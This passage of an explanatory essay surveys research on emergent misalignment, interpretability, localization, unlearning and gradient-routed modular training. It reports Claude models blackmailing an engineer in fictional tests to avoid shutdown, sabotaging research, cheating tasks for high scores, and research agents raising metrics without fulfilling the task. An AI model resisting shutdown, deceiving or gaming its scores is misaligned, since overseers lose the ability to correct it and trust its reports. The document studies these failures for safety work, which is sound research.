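To narrow down the cause, Betley and colleagues trained separate models on secure code, on examples of complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code given to users who explicitly asked for it, for instance for teaching. None of these models became misaligned in the same way. Because the code in the teaching version was identical, the researchers infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters.

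Nadaf repeated the teaching comparison on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and got a different result. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. A more sensitive measurement of the first training step did support the explanation based on intent, but the difference between the two datasets was only about 7% of the effect they shared.

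Training on other kinds of data can have the same effect as training on insecure code. Betley and colleagues got it from number sequences that a model had generated when instructed to be evil, which often contained numbers such as 666. Other groups have got it from bad medical advice, extreme sports recommendations and examples of cheating on a task to get a high score. Cheating is the most worrying case for developers, because a model can learn it during ordinary reinforcement learning without anyone intending it.

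Stopping training early doesn't solve the problem. An open model from Alibaba began learning to write insecure code before step 40, and broad misalignment became distinguishable at about step 40. Both then kept growing. The effect also appeared in a base model with no post-training, so safety training can't be its only cause.

These experiments used large amounts of deliberately bad data. Betley and colleagues report another group's finding that at least 75% of the coding examples had to be insecure before the effect appeared. They also caution that their questions may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice. The experiments show that a transfer table can have large harmful entries in unexpected places, but they don't show how common such entries are in commercial training.

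### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

A model fine-tuned only on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice about medicine or bad advice in general, since both fit the examples. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, compared these two solutions in the same kind of model. The general solution had lower loss on the training data, held up better under small disturbances and had more influence on how the model predicted ordinary pretraining text.

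To make a model learn the narrow solution, Soligo and colleagues had to add a KL divergence loss, which penalizes the model for moving its output probabilities away from a reference. Without it, the model learned the general solution. They also report that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Engineers can usually predict which parts a new conveyor belt will affect, but people can't yet predict how changing one of a model's behaviours will affect the others.

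Researchers have two main explanations of why a general solution is available. One is that the model already represents characters, or personas, and bad examples make a bad character more likely on every topic. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, la Tour and colleagues, 2026) identified a "toxic persona" pattern in the network's activity that predicts whether a model will show emergent misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such patterns and retrieved recurring stories about villains and domination. Strengthening a single pattern made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned.

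The other explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has separate room for, so their patterns overlap. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* that strengthening one pattern also strengthens its neighbours, and that harmful patterns lie close to those the bad training data activates. Removing the training examples nearest to the harmful patterns reduced misalignment by 34.5%.

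Both explanations may be partly right, but they have different implications for coupling. If transfer comes from crowding, it is a side effect of how the network stores what it learns, and a network with more room might have less of it. If it comes from personas, the coupling reflects a real pattern in the text people write, in which someone who gives reckless medical advice is more likely to be reckless elsewhere. A developer would want to keep that link, so that training a model to be careful in one area also makes it more careful in others.

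### Blocking the spread

Some researchers have tried to keep the entry on the diagonal and erase the rest of its column. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, the method is to pick a few internal patterns that control misalignment and penalize the model for strengthening them. The total loss is

*L* = *L*(task) + λ × *L*(block)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty stays at zero until one of the chosen patterns moves past its level in a frozen copy of the original model, and only movement in the harmful direction counts.

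Across six kinds of bad advice and faulty code, the intervention reduced emergent misalignment by 93%. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. These side effects are small, especially as the task itself was to give harmful answers in one field. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained the model for much longer, the misalignment returned. Their evidence suggests that other internal pathways then produced the same behaviour.

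Nadaf removed a set of persona directions from the network's activity throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Adherence to the narrow behaviour also fell, from 90% to zero. This result is hard to interpret because both measures depend on the same alignment grade, and giving reckless advice in one field may simply be part of being reckless. A model trained on harmless data with the same directions removed kept its new behaviour in full, though Nadaf doesn't count that as independent evidence.

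Small changes in method can reverse the outcome. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model away from the persona direction during training, rather than deleting it, raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Drake and Eberstadt ran each condition only once, on a model half the size.

### Good behaviour spreads too

Good behaviour can spread through the same links as bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues restored alignment in models with emergent misalignment using a few hundred benign examples. The examples don't have to be about the behaviours that went wrong. Betley and colleagues note that even a narrow task from an unrelated field works.

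This counts against the simplest version of premise 4. If tight coupling made safety slow to improve, a model whose behaviours had all gone wrong together should have needed each behaviour repaired separately. But this is a favourable case, because these models had recently behaved well and training may only have had to undo a recent change. The result may not apply to instilling good behaviour that a model never had.

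Anthropic tried to do that with an older failure of its Claude models, some of which blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of further training for Claude Sonnet 4, using three fictional dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
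|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Acting well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Acting well in similar dilemmas, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The first attempt used about 10,000 examples in which the AI faced nearly the same temptation as in the test and didn't give in, but this barely helped. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning worked far better. In the most efficient training, the AI advised a user about a difficult situation rather than face one itself. It gave thoughtful answers in line with Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

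The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude draft each piece of advice and then rewrite it to fit the constitution better. When they skipped the rewriting, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, almost as high as with no training.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but did not improve the results of separate, broader audits. The model trained on giving advice did best on an overall measure of misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, misbehaved much more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5, in situations far from its training. A developer who ran only the blackmail test would have missed this, because Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero.

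In another experiment the researchers trained a base model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories concerned blackmail, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in environments that targeted harmlessness. All this work comes from one company testing its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why some of the methods work.

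### When training doesn't spread far enough

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier account from inside the same company in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues were looking for training that generalizes, and they discarded or downgraded several kinds that didn't. They attribute the original blackmail problem to safety training that didn't transfer. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, nearly all the safety examples were conversations without tool use. That had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but the good behaviour didn't carry over when a model worked as an agent, reading emails and taking actions.

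Even superficial features of an example could limit how far a model generalised from it. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. When the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations, results on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use in those conversations.

On safety, people seem to complain more often that behaviours are coupled too loosely than too tightly. For example, suppose a model faces 1,000 kinds of situation and developers can measure its behaviour in 100 of them. If training raises its score in those 100 by 20 points, some share of that gain carries over to the other 900.

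| Share of the gain that carries over | Gain where developers measure | Average gain across all situations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 11 points |
| 0% | 20 points | 2 points |
| −10% | 20 points | 0.2 points |
| −20% | 20 points | −1.6 points |

Developers see the same 20-point gain in every case. Complete separation between situations is the goal under the argument from coupling, but it leaves the model hardly improved outside their tests. Slightly harmful transfer can make the model worse overall.

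Developers may have some control over how much of a change carries over to other behaviours. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the model's intended behaviour before giving them the usual alignment examples. Two models given identical alignment examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. Earlier training can therefore change the entries in a transfer table, whereas the links in McNerney and colleagues' model are fixed.

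### How fast measured failures improve

If harmful side effects were the main obstacle, researchers should struggle even with safety problems they can measure well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides the most direct test. AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs, and exploiting loopholes in a goal. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

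For each failure the agents had to improve on three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share closed = (score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which is zero if any share is zero. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and left a third unchanged would score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 33%. This scoring is close to the rule that no component may get worse, under which coupling does the most damage in the random-search model.

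In Anthropic's *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents made steady progress on all ten failures. The best method for each failure also improved results on another benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison with humans favours the agents. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method and could not revise it after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison does show how much it helps to get a score quickly. On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

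When an agent optimized only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalize, and there were signs that other abilities got worse. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, but noise alone wouldn't usually make all ten scores fall. The check meant to reject harmful methods could reliably catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

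Fixing one failure can worsen another, so Chen and colleagues also tested for this. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to fix, which had been through little of Anthropic's alignment training, and rejected any solution that significantly worsened one of the ten failures. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution, which used about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a behavioural audit. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

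Side effects ruled out some attempts but didn't prevent rapid progress on ten problems at once. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, during which Morrison and colleagues saw safety training erode.

### Coupling or a missing score

The fast cases all had a score to measure progress. Chen and colleagues say that without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to optimize. Some failures are too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for them. Others may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each observation takes a long and expensive run. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

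Even when a score exists, it can measure the wrong thing. *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, an account of three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact, describes agents that raised a metric without fulfilling the task's purpose. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the work.

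A missing or misleading score therefore explains slow progress on safety better than tight coupling does. Where researchers could measure a failure, they often reduced it within days, even in the densely connected networks that premise 4 implies should resist improvement. Coupling matters because it determines how much a missing score hinders developers. If good behaviour spreads widely, a few scores can stand in for many, but if it spreads poorly, as Lindsey reports, developers need a new measurement for nearly every kind of situation and won't notice harm that training does where they don't measure.

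## Locating and removing a property inside a network

A developer who knew which part of a network produced a behaviour would depend less on testing the model in every kind of situation. She could monitor that part while the model runs, change it, or delete it. This is fairly easy in a modular system, because the designers decided where each function would go. The location of a language model's functions is usually not chosen by anyone, so researchers have to look for them after training or control the training so that a function ends up in a chosen place.

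### Four meanings of "located here"

A researcher who says that a property is located in some part of a network may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | Claim about the part | Example: a car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The property shows up there | Speedometer |
| Necessary | The property fails without it | Fuel pump |
| Editable | Changing it changes the property | Engine computer |
| Dedicated | It does nothing else | Speed limiter |

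A speedometer shows a car's speed, but breaking it doesn't slow the car. The car can't move without its fuel pump, but a mechanic who wanted to lower the top speed wouldn't change the pump. He could lower the top speed through the engine computer, but the computer also controls the ignition, so removing it would stop the car. The speed limiter is the only part that controls top speed and can be removed while leaving the car able to run.

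To delete a property from a network without other damage, a developer needs a part that the property depends on and that serves no other function. Otherwise, the deletion will leave the property in place or damage something else.

Facts in language models can often be read from neurons that aren't individually necessary. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward networks, and when active it adds a fixed pattern to the running state that later layers read. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked for the neurons that facts depend on. These neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, but the model usually got the fact wrong only after many of them were changed.

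Finding where a model uses a fact doesn't show where to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. They located each fact with Causal Tracing. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.92. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. They then copy the internal activity of a few layers from the undisturbed run into the noisy one. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those layers carry information about the fact.

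Next they overwrote each fact with a false one, editing one layer at a time. Tracing was little help in choosing where to edit. The correlation between the tracing effect at a layer and the success of edits there was near zero in most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, where such edits are usually made. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised that to 94.8%. Edits achieved 99% of the possible change at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. An edit can evidently override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it.

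*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with truthfulness. Wang and Veitch used a model with 1,024 attention heads, the units that bring in information from other tokens. They trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell true answers from false ones, and picked the 16 heads where it was most accurate. A standard edit to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, while the same kind of edit to 16 random heads had much less effect. Most researchers would have taken this as good evidence that truthfulness was located in the chosen heads.

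But the standard edit was weak. When Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each location, editing the random heads often worked as well as editing the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. They then edited 24 randomly picked heads one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as the one that could use every head, though the classifier had not been especially accurate on any of those five heads. Since truthfulness could be edited in many places, a successful edit in one place did not show that truthfulness was located there.

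Even a part with a clear meaning may be involved in more than one fact. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an open model from Meta that adds the name "John" in two unrelated cases, for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking program John the Ripper. A developer who deleted the neuron to weaken the model's knowledge of hacking tools might also weaken its knowledge of the Bible.

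### Counting connections

Another approach is to ignore what the parts mean and look for groups of neurons with many connections inside the group and few outside. Network scientists measure this with the modularity score *Q*:

*Q* = (1/2*m*) × Σ (*A*ᵥᵥᵥ − *k*ᵥ*k*ᵥᵥ/2*m*), summed over all pairs of neurons in the same group

*v* and *w* are two neurons, *A* is 1 if they are connected and 0 if they aren't, each *k* is one neuron's number of connections, and *m* is the total number of connections. The subtracted term is the number of connections expected between the pair by chance. *Q* is the share of connections that fall inside groups, minus the share expected by chance.

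Suppose six neurons form two groups of three, with every neuron connected to the others in its group and a single link between the groups. Six of the seven connections (86%) fall inside a group, compared with 50% expected by chance, so *Q* is the difference, 0.36. If all six neurons were connected to one another, only 6 of the 15 connections (40%) would fall inside the same two groups, and *Q* would be −0.1.

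Early work with such measures gave mixed results. In 2005 Kashtan and Alon reported that small networks became modular when simulated evolution kept switching between goals that shared subgoals. A 2022 attempt to reproduce their neural-network experiment mostly failed, and the networks remained non-modular. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues applied a related score to networks trained in the ordinary way. These usually divided into clusters better than untrained networks, and often better than random networks with the same distribution of weights.

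So training tends to produce some structure. But a high score doesn't establish any of the four kinds of location, because the score doesn't measure what the connections do. Two strong connections can cancel each other out, and a tightly linked cluster may have no function that a person would recognise.

### Superposition

Many researchers came to believe that neurons were the wrong parts to study. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation for such neurons was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing each concept as a pattern across several neurons.

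Take two neurons and three concepts, with these patterns:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 1 | 0 |
| **Car** | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| **Tree** | −0.5 | −0.87 |

The reading for a concept is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by that neuron's value in the concept's pattern. If the picture contains only a cat, the reading is 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the other concepts, which later layers can treat as zero. If it contains a cat and a car, the reading for each is only 0.5. The scheme works well as long as the concepts rarely occur together.

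Sharing neurons between features is also a form of coupling. Deleting neuron 1 removes "cat" entirely and cuts the readings for "car" and "tree" to 0.75. If networks store most of what they learn in this way, no neuron is dedicated to a single feature. Researchers therefore trained a second model, called a sparse autoencoder, to re-express a network's activity as a longer list of features, few of which are active at once.

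### The dispute over neurons in 2026

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had helped find the circuit that first made superposition seem likely. In that circuit, information about cars appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Re-examination showed that nothing in the network used that combination, so the information was not necessary even though it was readable.

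Cammarata's other evidence from image models concerns InceptionV1, the network in which researchers had found the most tangled neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones, so a single car neuron responded to many kinds of car.

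Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

That difference is partly due to better tools and newer models, and partly to the choice of what to count. Cammarata says the figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored, and on what qualifies as "one thing". A neuron that responds strongly to the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to voyages in general. Cammarata regards these as extensions of one concept, but a developer deleting the neuron would have to count them as side effects.

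Other researchers have reached similar conclusions by different methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap, publishing through Anthropic, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

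*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, also presents neurons as sparse units that researchers can describe concisely. In reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) points out that the companion paper's sparsity figures come from a single model, in which keeping only the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the selected experts raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to stay within the same limit on loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed was about 20 times as high because the largest model has far more neurons.

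These findings are compatible, because each neuron may have a clear meaning even as the number of neurons someone must read to explain one word keeps growing. For localization, that number matters more than the clarity of each neuron. A single neuron's main job might be recognising the word "voyage", but a developer wants to find a property such as truthful reporting, which may depend on thousands of neurons that also do other work.

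Readable neurons are still useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used them to detect harmful text, which they did better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had been through further training. The paper also used them to study unlearning, in which developers train a finished model to forget a subject, and found that most of the methods tested appeared to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

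Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks into interpretable parts and describe how they interact, but a complete explanation of a network is no longer its main aim. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete explanation had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text were improving and already formed the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs.

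The change is partly due to urgency. According to Lindsey, newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers learn less from reading it. Monitoring is a much easier goal than removal because a monitor for hidden reasoning needs only a readable signal, which doesn't have to come from a necessary or dedicated part of the network.

### Training with fewer connections

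Developers can also make a network easier to take apart by limiting its connections from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each neuron had only a few links. They then removed everything a model didn't need for a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. In one model, the remaining circuit had one neuron that detected quotation marks and another that distinguished single from double marks. An attention head then copied the result to the end of the text.

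At equal pretraining loss, these circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models. But the sparse models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to match an ordinary model's capability, which a developer who wants the best performance available could not accept. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between capability and interpretability, though the researchers had trouble keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

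### How gradient routing works

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. It is much less demanding than separating every subject because it separates only those a developer chooses. The developer reserves some weights for a subject, such as virology, and controls which weights each training example can change. After training, deleting the reserved weights should delete what the model learned about that subject.

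Suppose a network has two weights, a core weight of 0.2 and a module weight of 0. Its output on virology is their sum, and the right answer is 1. The core weight starts above zero because some of what the core learned from other subjects also helps with virology. The error is 0.8, and its gradient is the same for both weights. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary training raises each weight by 0.4, to 0.6 and 0.4. The output is now correct, but if the developer deletes the module, the core still gives 0.6.

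With gradient routing, the output is still the sum of both weights, but a virology example changes only the module's weight. That weight rises to 0.4, then 0.6, then 0.7, and approaches 0.8, while the core's weight stays at 0.2. Deleting the module returns the output to 0.2, which the core learned from other subjects and which routing can't remove.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built a larger version called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer of their transformer has a large core feed-forward network, which is always active, and several small auxiliary modules, one per restricted subject. The layer's output is the sum of the active parts:

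*h*(out) = *E*₁(*h*(in)) + Σ *m*ᵢ*E*ᵢ(*h*(in))

*E*₁ is the core, each other *E*ᵢ is a module, and *m*ᵢ is 1 when module *i* is on and 0 when it is off. The label on the data determines which modules are on during training, and the developer decides afterwards which modules each user gets, so no router chooses them.

Training proceeds in batches of labelled text.

1. For a batch on a restricted subject, the program runs the core together with that subject's module and calculates the error.
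2. It always updates the module. It updates the core and the other shared weights only some of the time, with a probability that the developers set.
3. For a batch of general text, it runs the core and always updates it. With another set probability, it also switches on a randomly chosen module and updates that.
4. When training is over, the developer switches off the modules for subjects that a given user shouldn't have.

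Using random modules in step 3 trains the core to work whether or not a module is present. Without them, the core did well alone but noticeably worse with a module switched on. With a random module in every general batch, the core came to depend on having one and did badly alone. Roland and colleagues settled on using random modules at a moderate rate, which in effect trains an interface between the core and its modules.

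### What GRAM can remove

To measure removal, Roland and colleagues used a compute ratio. They recorded how the loss of an ordinary model on each subject fell during training, and then asked how far through that training the ordinary model had reached the same loss as the model under test:

compute ratio = (training steps at which the ordinary model matched the tested model's loss) / (training steps at which it reached its own final loss)

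A ratio of 1 means the tested model is as good on that subject as the fully trained ordinary model. A ratio of 0.6 means it is only as good as the ordinary model was after 60% of its training. Since most learning happens early, such a model is missing less than 40% of the knowledge. If loss were proportional to the number of training steps to the power −0.1, for example, its loss would be only about 5% higher than the fully trained model's.

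The first test used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters, each had their own module in a model with 26 million parameters. The benchmark for success was filtering, which meant training five separate models, one on the general stories alone and four that each added one restricted topic. The test also included unlearning and a simpler modular method that trains a base model on general data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on called an adapter for each topic.

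| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after relearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters on a frozen base | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios for removed topics look high because a story about aliens mostly uses the same words as any other story. The change is easier to see in the text the models wrote. In one opening, a boy hears a strange whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when it had the alien module, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't.

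The last column comes from a relearning test, in which the researchers gave each model a little more training on the removed topics. The unlearned model recovered almost completely, while GRAM recovered about as much as the filtered models, which had not been trained on the topics before. Roland and colleagues say the test represents a limited adversary and that more data or computation should partly restore a removed topic even in a filtered model. In their later experiments, the test used about half a million tokens per topic.

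GRAM's developers can choose how strongly to separate the subjects. When restricted stories never updated the core, the ratios were 0.90 for general stories, 0.88 for topics kept and 0.69 for topics removed. When they always updated it, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Coupling the subjects through shared learning improved results for all three groups, including the topics that the developers wanted to be able to remove.

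The second test was more realistic. It used models with 800 million parameters, trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus 40 million tokens on each of four restricted subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. GRAM again came close to separate filtered models on general text, on the subjects kept and on the subjects removed, and so did the adapters. Keeping a subject's data away from the shared weights therefore seems to matter more than how it is done.

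When the researchers switched on several parts at once, the adapters interfered with one another, but GRAM did as well on virology with all four modules active as with one. This affects how much training is needed. Filtering needed five training runs to produce one model with no restricted subjects and four models with one each, while GRAM needed a single run. If users could have any combination of the four subjects, filtering would need 16 runs.

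Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size, and removal worked better in larger models. They suggest this is because small models improve on virology mostly by learning general language, which the core learns anyway, while more of the improvement in larger models comes from learning virology itself. They trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes, and they changed a detail of the training method for the largest, which made its score on kept subjects unusually high.

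Five billion parameters is still small, and nobody yet knows whether post-training would preserve the separation. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task.

### When the labels are wrong or the model already exists

Filtering and routing both depend on good labels, which are hard to get for trillions of tokens. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. Filtering with it would discard more than 8% of the training data, most of it harmless.

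Routing can cope with missing labels better than filtering. When Roland and colleagues hid half the labels, the compute ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or adapters. The example with two weights suggests why. Once the module has learned virology, the combined output on an unlabelled virology text is already nearly right, so the error is small and the core learns little from the text. Researchers call this absorption but have not confirmed how it works in large networks.

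Shilov and colleagues earlier tested a stricter method, selective gradient masking. It reserves some neurons and attention heads for the subject to be removed, and training on text labelled with that subject updates only those parts. When training on text labelled as general, the program sets the reserved weights to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Training on unlabelled text updates the whole network.

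The method was used to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At any given level of performance on other subjects, the model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered articles, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%. The model needed about seven times as much further training to regain its biology as a model that had been through unlearning, and roughly as much as the filtered models. In tests on smaller models, less information leaked from unlabelled text into the general weights as model size increased.

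Both methods require developers to train a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. REX finds the experts that hazardous text uses more often than general text does, copies them, and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while the model processes general text without the copies and updates only the original experts. Extra terms in the loss train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep other text away from them. The developer can remove the copies before releasing the model and keep a full version for authorised users.

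In a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, removing the experts lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on a general-knowledge test by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then gave the models ordinary further training. Accuracy on the biology test rose from 44.1% to 78.3% for the model treated with the best unlearning method, close to the original model's 83.2%, and from 32.4% to 42.8% for the model treated with REX.

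REX left some hazardous knowledge in the original experts and some in layers that it doesn't change, so Jin and colleagues used a light round of unlearning to reduce what remained. The copied experts were largely, but not entirely, necessary for answering the biology questions. The result is still encouraging for premise 4 because it shows that developers can separate some knowledge even after a network has learned it in shared weights.

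### Knowledge, skill and honesty

Removing documents about a subject may not remove the associated skill. If a developer removes all cyberattack material from the training data, a model that is good at programming, reads documentation and can test its own ideas may still work out much of what that material would have taught it. The skill would then depend on abilities that developers want to keep, and routing would have the same limit as filtering. GRAM's cybersecurity results don't settle this, because they measure how well a model predicts papers on the subject rather than how well it performs on a hacking test.

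Honesty is harder to separate than either knowledge or skill, because no distinct set of documents teaches it. A classifier can tell from the words that a paper is about viruses, but a truthful report and a false one can use nearly the same words, and telling them apart requires knowing what happened. Developers could collect examples of deception, route them into a module and delete it, but the core would still need to understand deception to summarise a fraud trial or warn someone about a scam. Developers would also have to recognise the relevant examples, which may not look like deception. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the harmful training data was computer code, which a filter for dishonest text would probably have let through.

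Some safety properties are easier to isolate than honesty. There are recognisable examples of refusing dangerous requests, and BAR's safety expert was trained separately on its own data. But a part responsible for honesty would have to affect everything a model writes, whereas a virology module only has to affect what it writes about viruses. Even if developers put honesty in one part, that part would be linked to every other, so its column in a design structure matrix would be full.

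## Systems assembled from models, tools and ordinary code

A developer can limit what a network can do by putting ordinary code between it and the rest of the world, even if nobody can confine honesty to one part of the network. If a model can send email only through a program that rejects outside addresses, nobody needs to know which neurons choose the recipient. Much of the case for premise 5, that modular or scaffolded systems are less coupled and have acceptable drawbacks, depends on arrangements like this.

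### Drexler's services

Drexler (2019) made the fullest early argument for such systems in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Earlier writers on superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) had usually imagined a single agent with its own goals. Drexler thought it more useful to ask what AI systems do, which is to perform tasks for people. Each system would provide a bounded service, and one service would be developing new ones. AI could then speed up AI research without any one system rewriting itself. He gave translation as an example of a service that could become superhuman and remain safe.

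Drexler accepted that the networks inside these services might stay opaque. He proposed controlling the services at the boundaries between them. Restricting a service's information and resources would limit what it could do, and separate services could compete and check one another. He wrote that this would ease the problem of controlling advanced AI without solving it, and he warned that people could use the services to build dangerous agents.

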